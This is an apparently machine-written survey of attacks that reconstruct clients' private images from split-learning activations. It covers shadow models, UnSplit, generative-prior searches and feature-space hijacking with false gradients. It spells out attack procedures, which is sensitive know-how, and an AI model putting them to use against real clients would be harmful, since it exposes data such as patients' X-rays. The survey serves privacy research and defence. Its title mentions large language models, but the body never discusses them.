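# Reconstructing Images from Split Learning: Shadow-Model Attacks and Their Cost for Large Language Models

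## Split learning and what the server receives

Split learning trains one neural network across two parties, so that the party with the data does not have to hand them over. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The client, which might be a hospital with a store of X-rays, runs the first layers on its own machines. The server, which has more computing power, runs the rest. The server receives only the output of the client's last layer, but researchers have shown that this output is often enough to rebuild the images.

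Split learning comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed it for fields such as health care and finance, where labelled data are scarce and privacy obligations stop institutions from pooling them. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to hospitals, radiology centres and pathology laboratories, and calls the client's last layer the cut layer.

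### One training step

The client's layers compute a function f and the server's layers compute a function g, so the full model computes g(f(x)) for an image x. The image's label, such as a diagnosis, is y. One training step runs as follows.

1. The client takes a batch of images and computes z = f(x). These numbers are the cut-layer activations, which many papers call "smashed data".
2. The client sends z to the server, together with the labels y.
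3. The server computes the prediction g(z) and the loss ℓ(g(z), y), a number that measures how far the prediction is from the label.
4. The server works backwards through g, calculates how the loss depends on each of its weights, and adjusts them to reduce it.
5. The same calculation yields the gradient ∂ℓ/∂z, which states how the loss would change if each activation moved slightly. The server sends this gradient to the client.
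6. The client carries the calculation on through f and adjusts its own weights.

The last step works because of the chain rule, ∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂z)(∂z/∂θ), where θ denotes the client's weights. The server has just supplied the first factor and the client can compute the second on its own, so neither party needs to see the other's layers.

Split learning performs the same arithmetic as ordinary training, but divides it between two machines. Gupta and Raskar checked this on standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, a network trained on one machine reached 92.45% accuracy and the split version reached 92.43%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, both reached 57.1%.

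When there are several clients, they take turns training. The next client fetches the latest client-side weights, either directly from the client that trained last or as an encrypted file from a central store, and continues training from there. The server keeps a single g and receives the same kind of message from every client.

### The vanilla and U-shaped forms

In the vanilla form described above, the server sees the labels. This may already be a serious disclosure, since a label can be a patient's disease status. The U-shaped form avoids this by splitting the model into three parts, h(g(f(x))), and keeping both f and h on the client. The client sends f(x), the server returns g(f(x)), and the client applies the final layers h and computes the loss itself. During backpropagation, the client sends the gradient at the start of h to the server, which updates g and returns the gradient at the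 cut layer.

| | Vanilla | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Client runs | f | f and h |
| Server runs | g, including the last layers | g, the middle layers only |
| Server receives | activations and labels | activations and the gradient from h |
| Server computes the loss | yes | no |

The server receives the same activations f(x) in the U-shaped form as in the vanilla one, so in that respect the images are no better protected. The two forms differ in how much other information the server has. Other arrangements include one that passes activations through a series of clients before they reach the server, and a hybrid with federated learning. The attacks on images mostly concern the two forms in the table.

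### Why people use it

The usual alternative is federated learning, in which every client trains the whole model on its own data and sends weight updates to a server, which combines them. This is a lot of computation for a small clinic or a phone. Vepakomma and colleagues reported that when 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, each client needed 29.4 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations) under federated learning, about 190 times the 0.1548 needed under split learning.

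The saving in communication is less certain. For a different network and dataset, they found that split learning needed 6 gigabytes per client with 100 clients, compared with 3 for federated learning. With 500 clients, split learning needed less, at 1.2 gigabytes compared with 2.4. *TL++* (2026), a recent proposal for distributed training, gives a formula that explains the reversal. The data a client transfers in split learning is proportional to the number of images it processes times the number of activations at the cut, while in federated learning it is proportional to the number of weights in the model. Dividing a fixed dataset among five times as many clients gives each client a fifth of the images, so the split learning figure also falls to a fifth.

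Pooling data also produces better models. When Gupta and Raskar divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients, a network trained on one client's tenth of the data reached 72.53% accuracy, and one trained with all ten clients reached 92.45%.

These savings depend on a shallow cut. A common test network is ResNet-20, which has 20 layers, most of them grouped into nine blocks. The number of blocks on the client's side is the split level. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the client's share of the network at each level. At level 4 the client runs 9 layers with 29,424 of the network's roughly 274,000 weights, and at level 7 it runs 15 layers with 124,912. One more block would leave the client with more weights than the server, which defeats the purpose of handing work to a stronger machine. This limits how many layers a client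 can add to hide its data.

Training is also often sequential, with clients waiting for one another. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* that the protocol has no robust way to verify that everyone is training honestly.

Proponents have also presented privacy as a benefit of split learning. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), a study on five health datasets, concluded that split learning matched federated learning in accuracy and carried a lower risk of inversion, the recovery of inputs. Whether the risk is lower depends on what the server can do with the activations.

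### What the server has and what it lacks

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the server receives the activations for a batch of 128 images at every step, and training passes over the whole dataset many times. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while the seventh block of a standard ResNet-20 outputs 64 maps of 8 by 8, which is 4,096 numbers. The client's layers discard information about the image, but not simply because their output is too small to hold it.

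The server also has its own layers g, which are useful to an attacker because they have adapted to the client's activations during training on the private images. In vanilla split learning, the server has the labels too.

The server does not have f. It does not know the client's weights, and the bigger obstacle is that it cannot run the client's layers on inputs of its choosing. With that access, it could mount a routine attack by feeding in many public images, recording the activations, and training a network to map the activations back to the images. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) note in *Unleashing the Tiger* that split learning rules out this standard attack because the server cannot query the client's network.

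The server faces a further difficulty because the client updates the weights of f at every step. The same photograph therefore produces different activations in the next pass over the data, and anything the server works out about f early in training goes out of date.

Sources disagree about whether the server knows the architecture of f (the type and arrangement of its layers). Pasquini and colleagues describe a protocol in which the clients choose the design and tell the server only what it needs. Zhu and colleagues first assume that both sides agree on the architecture beforehand, then relax that assumption. In the original proposal, the server sends the first client a description of the layers in order to control the architecture. It therefore seems unwise for a client to rely on the architecture being secret from the server.

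Gupta and Raskar granted that the server could build a network to decode the activations into images if it knew the client's current weights, but argued that it could not discover those weights. Their argument concerns a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. The N outputs of such a layer can appear in N! different orders without changing what the network as a whole computes. With 4,096 outputs, testing every order at one second each would take longer than the age of the universe.

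They offered this argument only as a sketch, and it has a gap. The N! arrangements are functionally equivalent, so an attacker does not need to find the one the client uses. The order does matter at the cut, but the server's layers have already adapted to it. The argument also does not apply to convolutional layers, which make up the client's entire part of a ResNet-20. More generally, decoding does not require the client's exact weights, and a network that behaves roughly as f does may be good enough.

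### Passive and active servers, training and inference

Attacks differ in how far the server departs from the protocol. A passive server, also called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the protocol but analyses the messages it receives. An active server breaks the protocol, most importantly by returning false gradients. The client updates f using whatever gradient it receives, so the server can steer the client's network towards outputs that are easier to decode.

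Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, judge that active attacks can do more damage and that passive ones are harder to detect. A client that monitors its gradients might notice false ones from an active server, but a passive server sends only correct gradients and runs its analysis on its own hardware.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, distinguish split learning from split inference, in which the two parties use a finished model to make predictions. No gradients return in split inference, so the server cannot use them to steer the client's layers. But f no longer changes, so an attacker can study it for as long as it likes. Zhu and colleagues consider split inference more vulnerable for this reason. A successful attack on split inference is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work during training.

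### The parts of an attack

Most of the attacks combine a few components.

**Auxiliary data** are data the attacker holds that resemble the client's. For example, if the client trains on faces, the attacker collects other faces. The two sets need not share any images. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the attacker has such data because the client and server must discuss the task before choosing a network, so the server knows what to collect. Some attacks also need labels for these images.

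A **shadow model** is the attacker's own network, trained to imitate layers the attacker cannot see. Here it stands in for f and is written f̃. The attacker can run any image through f̃, which replaces the query access to f that the protocol withholds. Other names in the literature include simulator, pseudo-client, substitute client and surrogate.

A **decoder** is a network trained to turn activations back into images. The attacker takes auxiliary images x′, computes f̃(x′), and trains the decoder until decoder(f̃(x′)) is close to x′. The attacker then gives the decoder the client's real activations f(x). This works only if f̃ and f represent images similarly. If they don't, a decoder that reconstructs the attacker's own images almost perfectly may still produce nonsense from the client's activations.

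A **discriminator** is a network that learns to tell two sources of data apart, an idea borrowed from generative adversarial networks, which use it to produce realistic images. Suppose the discriminator D outputs the probability that a set of activations came from the client. Its training minimises

−log D(f(x)) − log(1 − D(f̃(x′))),

which is small when D gives the client's activations a probability near 1 and the shadow model's a probability near 0. The attacker trains f̃ in the opposite direction, so that D mistakes its output for the client's. If D can do no better than chance it answers 0.5 every time, and each of the two terms equals about 0.69. A discriminator can compare images in the same way, which pushes a decoder towards pictures that look real.

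### The other meaning of "shadow model"

The term "shadow model" predates the attacks on split learning and originally had a different meaning. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wanted to determine whether a given record was in the training set of a finished classifier, which they could query but not inspect. Models often behave differently on data they were trained on, typically with more confidence. To learn this difference, the attacker trains several shadow models on its own datasets, so it knows which records each model was trained on. It labels the models' outputs "in" or "out" and trains an attack model on them.

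The attack had a median accuracy of 94% against classifiers built with Google's commercial service and 74% against those built with Amazon's, each trained on 10,000 retail records. On Texas hospital discharge data, median accuracy exceeded 70%.

Shadow models are used differently in membership inference and split learning. In membership inference, the shadow model copies a whole classifier and helps the attacker infer whether a record they already have was in the training data. In split learning, it copies only the client's layers, without any queries to the original, and helps the attacker reconstruct an image they have never seen. Pasquini and colleagues add to the confusion by calling their auxiliary data a "shadow dataset".

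The distinction also means that compute estimates from membership inference do not carry over directly to split learning. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) explains that membership inference typically takes many shadow models to capture the randomness of training data, which becomes computationally burdensome for large models. *ML-Leaks* (2018), however, describes a version with a single shadow model. An attack on split learning usually needs one imitation of f, which is only part of a network.

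### Measuring how good a reconstruction is

Researchers test an attack by comparing each reconstructed image with the original, which a real attacker would not have. They commonly use four measures for this comparison.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the simplest measure of how closely two images match. It is the average squared difference between them over every pixel and colour channel, so identical images have an MSE of zero. The best attack by Zhu and colleagues reached an MSE of 0.0212 on CIFAR-10 at split level 7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The square root is about 0.146, so a typical pixel value is off by about 15% of the full range.

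Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE),

where R is the range of possible pixel values. With R = 1, an MSE of 0.0212 gives about 16.7 dB. Higher is better, and each tenfold reduction in MSE adds 10 dB. For comparison, compressed photographs usually score between 30 and 50 dB, so 16.7 dB is a long way from a clean copy even if the subject is easy to recognise.

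An MSE is hard to interpret without a baseline. A natural baseline is an attacker that ignores the activations and always guesses the dataset's average colour. Its MSE equals the variance of the pixel values. The commonly published standard deviations for CIFAR-10's red, green and blue channels are about 0.247, 0.244 and 0.262. Squaring them gives variances of 0.061, 0.059 and 0.068, which average to about 0.063, or 12 dB. By this measure, an attack with an MSE of 0.06 has recovered almost nothing. An attack with an MSE of 0.0212 has removed about two thirds of the baseline error.

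Pixel scales need checking before results from different papers are compared. Some papers scale pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every difference and quadruples every squared difference. The same reconstruction then has a mean squared error of 0.085 instead of 0.0212, and the flat-colour baseline rises to about 0.25. PSNR stays the same if R is set to 2.

Both measures treat pixels independently and miss much of what people see. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) shows this with a photograph of a boat distorted in five ways, each adjusted to an MSE of 210 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which is a PSNR of about 25 dB. The slightly brightened version looked almost unharmed, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions looked bad.

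Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two images on three counts: average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast are equalised. In its usual form, for patches a and b,

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)),

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σₐ_b the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for the image is the average over patches, and identical images score 1. The brightened boat scored 0.99, the contrast-stretched one 0.92, the one with scattered black and white specks 0.77, the blurred one 0.71 and the compressed one 0.69.

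Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network to compare two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them on which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. The internal activations of image classifiers predicted these judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM did. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the calculation. LPIPS passes both images through the classifier and scales the activations at several layers with learned weights. It then averages the differences between the two sets of activations over the image at each layer and adds up the averages. Identical images score 0, and lower scores are better.

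The choice of measure can change whether a reconstruction attack appears to succeed. Blurring a picture changes its MSE only a little, so a decoder that produces vague, averaged shapes may score fairly well on MSE and PSNR even when a person would struggle to say what the picture shows. LPIPS penalises that vagueness, but a perceptual score alone may not show that a sharp, realistic image has the wrong face. LPIPS values also depend on which classifier supplies the activations, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same one.

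## Inverting the client's layers by searching for the input

An attacker can undo the client's layers by guessing an image, running the guess through the same layers, and adjusting it until its activations match the ones the client sent. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) traces the idea to Fredrikson and colleagues, who used gradient descent to rebuild training data from a small network's confidence scores. In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (2019), He, Zhang and Lee applied it to split inference, where the client's layers no longer change. They asked how well a passive server could reconstruct the client's images if it knew the client's weights, if it could only run its own images through the client's layers, and if it had neither kind of access.

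### Known weights, queries, or neither

With known weights (the "white-box" case), the attacker starts from a uniform grey image and changes its pixels to minimise

‖f(x) − z‖² + λTV(x),

where z is the set of activations the client sent. The attacker knows f, so it can calculate how each pixel affects the distance and move all of them in the right direction at once. TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It steers the search away from speckled images that happen to produce the right activations. Deeper cuts call for a larger λ, because the activations then say less about the image and the attacker has to lean more on what images generally look like. They also take longer: He and colleagues used 500 steps for shallow cuts and 5,000 for deep ones.

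In the "black-box" case, the attacker can query the client's own layers and trains a decoder on their outputs. Split learning prevents this routine attack because the server cannot query those layers.

In the remaining "query-free" case, the attacker holds the server's layers g fixed and trains a shadow model f̃ so that g(f̃(x′)) gives the correct labels for auxiliary images x′. The attacker then runs the white-box search on f̃ in place of the client's layers.

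He and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 with a network of six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM, for cuts after three of the convolutional layers. The auxiliary images come from the same collection as the client's training images but do not overlap with them.

| Attacker | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights | 37.6 / 1.00 | 19.5 / 0.69 | 13.4 / 0.16 |
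| Queries, decoder trained on auxiliary images | 49.0 / 1.00 | 19.4 / 0.68 | 14.0 / 0.22 |
| Queries, decoder trained on random noise | 48.6 / 1.00 | 12.8 / 0.29 | 12.4 / 0.04 |
| Shadow model, client's architecture | 21.5 / 0.91 | 11.5 / 0.17 | 12.0 / 0.01 |
| Shadow model, different architecture | 13.1 / 0.16 | 11.3 / 0.05 | 11.5 / 0.08 |

He and colleagues count an image with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable. An image filled with the average colour scores about 12 dB on CIFAR-10, so the shadow-model attack recovered essentially nothing from the fourth layer onwards. They state in the abstract that an attacker without queries can accurately recover an arbitrary input. On CIFAR-10, this holds only when the cut is after the first layer and the attacker has either the client's architecture or its training set.

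The shadow model, rather than the search, limited the attack. He et al. also trained a shadow model with the help of queries and ran the same search on it. At the fourth layer this reached 18.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.69, close to the result with the true weights. No shadow model trained without queries exceeded 12.7 dB or an SSIM of 0.27 at that layer. These models probably did worse because their training only requires g to classify the output of f̃ correctly, and many different activations for the same picture meet that requirement.

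### UnSplit: guessing the image and the weights together

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, gave the attacker even less. Their passive server knows the architecture of f and receives the activations, but has no auxiliary images and no queries. It therefore has two unknowns, the image and the client's weights, and searches for both:

1. The server creates a copy f̃ of the client's network with random weights, and a blank image x̃.
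2. It holds the weights fixed and changes the image to reduce the mean squared error between f̃(x̃) and z, plus λTV(x̃).
3. It holds the image fixed and changes the weights to reduce the same error, without the total variation term.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until neither brings much improvement.

Erdoğan and colleagues alternate in this way because changing both at once often gave poor results. The search takes minutes per image, and it works on a client before or after training.

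They tested it on small convolutional networks, averaging over 50 images per dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, images reconstructed from a trained client had an MSE of 0.048 with one client layer and 0.098 with six. The copied client was sometimes more useful than the images. When attached to the server's layers, the one-layer copy classified 97.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for the original, while the six-layer copy classified 63.3% correctly. On CIFAR-10, the MSE rose from about 0.05 with one layer to 0.089 with six, and the copy's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 18.5%, compared with 71% for the original.

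These errors are large. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the flat-colour guess has an MSE of about 0.063 on CIFAR-10 and, by the same calculation, about 0.095 on MNIST. UnSplit has a lower error only when the client holds a single layer on CIFAR-10, or up to three layers on MNIST.

Erdoğan and colleagues also worked out how many queries the decoder of He and colleagues would need to match UnSplit. With one client layer, it would need 12 queries for MNIST and 42 for CIFAR-10, and with four layers, about 70 for each. Knowing the architecture therefore helped the attacker no more than a few dozen queries would have. UnSplit produced better images than the earlier shadow-model attack, but in that comparison neither attacker had a dataset, and the shadow-model attack was designed to use one.

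Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, ran the published UnSplit code and could not fully reproduce its results. The reconstructed images were good with one client layer but much worse than reported with deeper cuts.

### Why matching activations does not mean matching images

UnSplit can drive its error to zero and still have the wrong image. Suppose the client has a single linear layer, z = Wx, where x lists the image's pixels. Take any invertible matrix A, and let the attacker guess the image Ax and the weights WA⁻¹. Then

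(WA⁻¹)(Ax) = Wx = z.

The guess reproduces the activations exactly, whatever A is.

A two-pixel example shows this. Let the rows of W be (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let x = (0.9, 0.2), so the activations are (1.3, 2.9). If we swap the two pixels and also swap the columns of W, the image becomes (0.2, 0.9) and the rows of W become (2, 1) and (1, 3), but the activations are still (1.3, 2.9). The same method can shuffle every pixel in a photograph until it looks like static. Collecting more images does not help, because one A can shuffle all of them and the same altered weights will fit every one.

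An attacker who knows W does not have this problem and, in the example, can compute x = W⁻¹z. If the client's layers discard information, however, several images may produce the same activations, so even an attacker who knows the weights may be unsure which image was the input.

Training might seem to settle the matter. The server watches the activations change as the client updates W, and it supplied the gradient behind each update. Semenov and colleagues proved that for a one-layer linear client this is not enough. Write δ for the gradient at the cut and γ for the step size. The client's weights become W − γδxᵀ, so its next activations for the same image are

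Wx − γδ(xᵀx).

An imaginary client with the image Ax and the weights WA⁻¹ would receive the same gradient, and its next activations would be

Wx − γδ(xᵀAᵀAx).

The two agree if AᵀA is the identity matrix, that is, if A is orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices include rotations, reflections and reorderings of the pixels. Since the activations agree, the server returns the same gradient again, and the two clients remain indistinguishable throughout training.

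The proof therefore covers only orthogonal matrices, not all invertible ones. If A halves the brightness of every pixel and the weights double to compensate, the activations match at first but then move only a quarter as far at each step, which a server could in principle notice. If A shuffles the pixels and the weights are reordered to compensate, the activations continue to match throughout training. The proof also assumes ordinary gradient descent, or another method whose updates are linear in the gradients. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so rotations no longer match exactly. Shuffled pixels still do, because shuffling only changes the order in which Adam handles the weights.

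Semenov and colleagues extend the result to a server that knows the initial weights, and to an active server that sends arbitrary gradients. Both extensions require the client to apply an orthogonal transformation that the server does not know. Without one, a server that knows an invertible W can solve for the image directly. For clients with several layers, the argument covers the inputs to the last dense (fully connected) layer, not the images themselves. The claim that deeper dense networks protect images rests on experiments.

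The theorem also assumes that the server knows nothing about the data in advance. But an attacker reconstructing photographs knows at least that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and total variation heavily penalises a shuffled picture. Semenov and colleagues tested whether this knowledge was enough by running UnSplit on clients with one layer. They raised λ as high as 100, from 0.1 to 1 in the original experiments, and still recovered no images from the dense clients. In the table, both errors are MSEs, the image error is for normalised pixels, and accuracy is the trained model's accuracy on its ordinary task. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and MLP-Mixer is an image classifier built from dense layers.

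| Dataset | Client | Image error | Activation error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | dense | 0.27 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 98.4% |
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻² | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | dense | 0.19 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 88.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻² | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer | 1.398 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.056 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 93.6% |

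On MNIST, the attacker matched the dense client's activations several hundred thousand times more closely than the convolutional client's, but the dense client's reconstructed images had five times the error. The convolutional client's images were also better on Fashion-MNIST, despite their high error, which Semenov and colleagues attribute to background pixels of the wrong brightness.

### Why convolutional clients give more away

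A convolutional layer is also linear, so it has a matrix W, but most of that matrix is fixed in advance. For example, if a layer slides one 3 by 3 filter over a 32 by 32 pixel grey image, each output depends on at most nine neighbouring pixels. Each row of W therefore has at most nine non-zero entries out of 1,024, and the entries in every row come from the same nine numbers.

UnSplit's copy of the client is also convolutional, so its weights must follow the same pattern. This rules out most of the wrong answers before the search begins, because WA⁻¹ does not follow the pattern for most choices of A. Shuffling the pixels, for example, would require filters that reach across the whole image, which the copy cannot represent.

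The search can still produce a wrong image if the copy's filters compensate for the error. The image can be too dark if the filters are stronger, or its colour channels can be blended in the same way at every pixel if the filters undo the blending. Both errors leave the shapes in place. This fits the Fashion-MNIST result, where the clothes were recognisable but the background was wrong, and may partly explain why UnSplit's errors on CIFAR-10 are so close to those of a flat colour.

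He and colleagues had already seen the difference when they moved the cut through a small digit classifier one layer at a time. Their shadow-model attack became much worse at the first fully connected layer. They pointed out that such a layer mixes the whole image and usually has fewer outputs than inputs, and advised clients to run at least one themselves. In most convolutional networks, however, the fully connected layers come last, so the client would have to run all the convolutional layers too. Semenov and colleagues suggest an architecture with fully connected layers near the start, such as MLP-Mixer or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes each through a fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, their MLP-Mixer was about four percentage points less accurate than the convolutional network.

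### Image priors when the weights are known

A dense layer protects the client only while its weights are secret, but many applications use a vision model that anyone can download and leave its weights unchanged. The attacker can then run the white-box search. The remaining difficulty is that deep layers discard detail, so many images fit the activations about equally well. Total variation helps little here because it only favours smooth images.

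A generative model is a stronger guide. It has learned from many images to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. The attacker adjusts the code w, rather than the pixels, to minimise ‖f(G(w)) − z‖², where G is the generator. If G produces only faces, all of the attacker's guesses will be faces. Zhou and colleagues note that how well such priors work depends on how closely the images they learned from match the private ones.

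*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GLASS, an attack that uses StyleGAN, a family of image generators known for realistic faces. GLASS first searches over the random codes that StyleGAN takes as input, where a small step can change the picture a lot. It then searches over internal codes that control the image's features more independently. A variant, GLASS++, trains an encoder to predict a good starting point from the activations.

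Li and colleagues attacked an 18-layer face classifier (ResNet-18) using 40 images of 64 by 64 pixels. With the cut after the third block, GLASS reached an LPIPS of 0.140, compared with 0.298 for likelihood maximisation (LM), the best earlier search. LM generates the image with an untrained network and adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. GLASS++ reached an SSIM of 0.833, while an ordinary decoder reached 0.685. With a generator trained on a different collection of faces, the PSNR of GLASS++ fell from 26.6 to 24.0 dB.

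In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first find a good latent code, then work through StyleGAN2 block by block, adjusting the values that each block passes to the next. Early blocks control the overall shape of a face and later ones the details. Adjusting these values lets the search produce a wider range of images than the latent code alone, including some that are not faces, so the attack limits how far each set of values may move. Without that limit, the PSNR at their deepest cut fell from 21.8 to 18.7 dB.

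They also attacked a 152-layer network on images of 224 by 224 pixels, using a generator trained on a different face collection from the one under attack. At the shallowest of three cuts they reached a PSNR of 21.6 dB, compared with 19.4 for GLASS. At the deepest cut, the extra freedom raised PSNR only from 15.8 to 16.0 dB, though SSIM rose from 0.494 to 0.560. These scores also don't show whether the reconstructed face is the right person's, since a face generator will produce a convincing face even from uninformative activations.

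*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) replaced the face generator with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image model. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. At each step, DRAG estimates what the finished picture would look like, passes that estimate through the client's layers, and compares the result with the activations the client sent. It then adjusts the picture slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats each step several times because one adjustment is rarely enough.

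Their targets included CLIP-ViT-B/16, a public vision transformer with 12 layers that many systems use to interpret images. The test set had only ten images from each of three collections: faces, objects and everyday scenes. The table gives LPIPS (lower is better). "Pixel search" is He and colleagues' method, and the last column shows DRAG with a diffusion model trained only on pictures of bedrooms.

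| Cut after | Pixel search | LM | GLASS | DRAG | DRAG, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Layer 6 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.157 |
| Layer 9 | 0.513 | 0.214 | 0.431 | 0.097 | 0.394 |
| Layer 12 | 0.590 | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.186 | 0.494 |

At layer 3 the activations still determine the image almost completely, and LM, which has not learned from any images, does better than DRAG. At layer 12 the client has run the entire transformer, and only DRAG with its general-purpose model comes close to the original. So a deep cut gives much less protection than the earlier searches suggested, at least when the weights are public. Much of DRAG's success at deep cuts comes from the prior. With the wrong prior (the bedroom column), DRAG does worse than LM at layers 6 and 9 and loses most of its advantage at layer 12.

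Here too, which attack does better depends on the measure. Lei and colleagues also trained an ordinary decoder on half of the ImageNet photograph collection. At layer 12 it recovered more of the broad structure than DRAG, scoring 0.744 to 0.674 on a multi-scale version of SSIM, but its pictures looked less natural, with an LPIPS of 0.362 to DRAG's 0.186 (lower is better).

A good prior does not make up for missing weights. Li and colleagues also tried GLASS without the client's weights or any queries. With the cut after the second block, adapting the attack to this setting raised its SSIM from 0.152 to 0.392. GLASS++ had reached 0.833 when it had the weights, with the cut one block deeper.

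## Forcing the client to imitate the attacker's network

A passive server without the client's weights has to work out what the client's layers do, but an active server can change what they do by sending false gradients. In the feature-space hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues, the server builds an encoder whose outputs it can decode, then sends gradients that push the client's network towards producing the same kind of outputs.

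Feature-space hijacking trains the client's network f to copy the attacking server's network f̃, whereas most shadow-model attacks train f̃ to copy f. The server therefore needs only auxiliary images, which can be unlabelled. It does not need to know the weights or architecture of f, or even the task the client wants to learn.

### The three losses

The server trains an encoder f̃, a decoder and a discriminator D. In the table, x is a private image, x′ is an auxiliary image, and D gives the probability that a set of activations came from the attacker's encoder.

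| Network | Loss it minimises | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | ‖decoder(f̃(x′)) − x′‖² | The decoder learns to undo the encoder |
| Discriminator | log(1 − D(f̃(x′))) + log D(f(x)) | D learns to tell the encoder's outputs from the client's activations |
| Client's layers | log(1 − D(f(x))) | f learns to produce activations that D mistakes for the encoder's |

The server cannot minimise the third loss alone, because the client holds f. Instead, it calculates how that loss depends on the activations z = f(x) and sends the result to the client in place of the real gradient. The client's own backpropagation does the rest. If D turns a raw score u(z) into a probability with the sigmoid function σ, the false gradient is

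−σ(u(z)) ∂u/∂z.

The label y does not appear in this expression, and clients can use its absence to catch the attack.

Early in the attack, D easily recognises the client's activations, so σ(u(z)) in this expression is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes just when f has most to learn. In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein loss, which works on the raw score and whose gradient lacks this factor. They also penalised D for changing too steeply. They report that this made the attack much more stable and faster.

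A more direct loss would be the distance between f(x) and f̃(x), but the server cannot compute f̃(x) without x. D only compares the two collections of activations as a whole, so f could in principle give one face the activations that f̃ would give another without D detecting the mismatch. The experiments suggest that this mostly does not happen, perhaps because convolutional layers keep each part of a picture roughly in place. The attack may recover colours less reliably. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which proposes a passive attack and compares it with hijacking, reports noticeable colour shifts in some of the hijacking reconstructions.

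### The setup and inference phases

During the setup phase, each step looks like ordinary split learning to the client:

1. The client computes z = f(x) for a batch of images and sends it to the server.
2. The server draws a batch of auxiliary images and uses it to update the encoder and decoder.
3. The server updates D using the encoder's outputs and z.
4. The server passes z through D, calculates the gradient of the third loss and returns it to the client.
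5. The client updates f.

The inference phase begins once f produces activations that resemble the encoder's. The server then applies its decoder to what the client sends, so decoder(f(x)) is its reconstruction of x. Unlike UnSplit, this attack does not need a new search for every image.

The attack does not use the server's own layers g. In the U-shaped form, the server sends made-up inputs to the client's final layers and ignores the gradient that comes back. The attack works with any number of clients, including in variants where they train in parallel. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the larger batches of activations in those variants might help D. In the vanilla form, clients rely on the server to report how well the model performs, so a dishonest server can keep them training until its reconstructions are good enough.

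### What the attack recovered

Pasquini and colleagues attacked a residual network cut at four depths, with one to four residual blocks on the client's side. Their encoder had only two to four convolutional layers, which made it easier for the client to imitate. They made D deeper than the other networks so that it would detect small differences.

The experiments used four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot (handwritten characters in 1,623 classes, with few examples of each) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). Accurate reconstructions took about 1,000 setup steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, about 2,000 on Omniglot and about 3,000 on CelebA. One pass over MNIST in batches of 64 takes 938 steps, so an attack on digits can succeed in roughly one pass.

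A deeper cut slowed the attack but made little difference to the final error, whereas in the passive searches it usually made reconstructions worse. A likely reason is that layers trained to classify images learn to discard details that do not help with classification. Under hijacking, the client's layers instead learn to match an encoder that preserves those details.

The reported errors use pixel values from −1 to 1, so they are four times as large as they would be on the 0 to 1 scale. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) ran the attack without interruption and measured image quality by SSIM, which averaged 0.85 on MNIST, 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The attack works much better on simple pictures than on varied ones.

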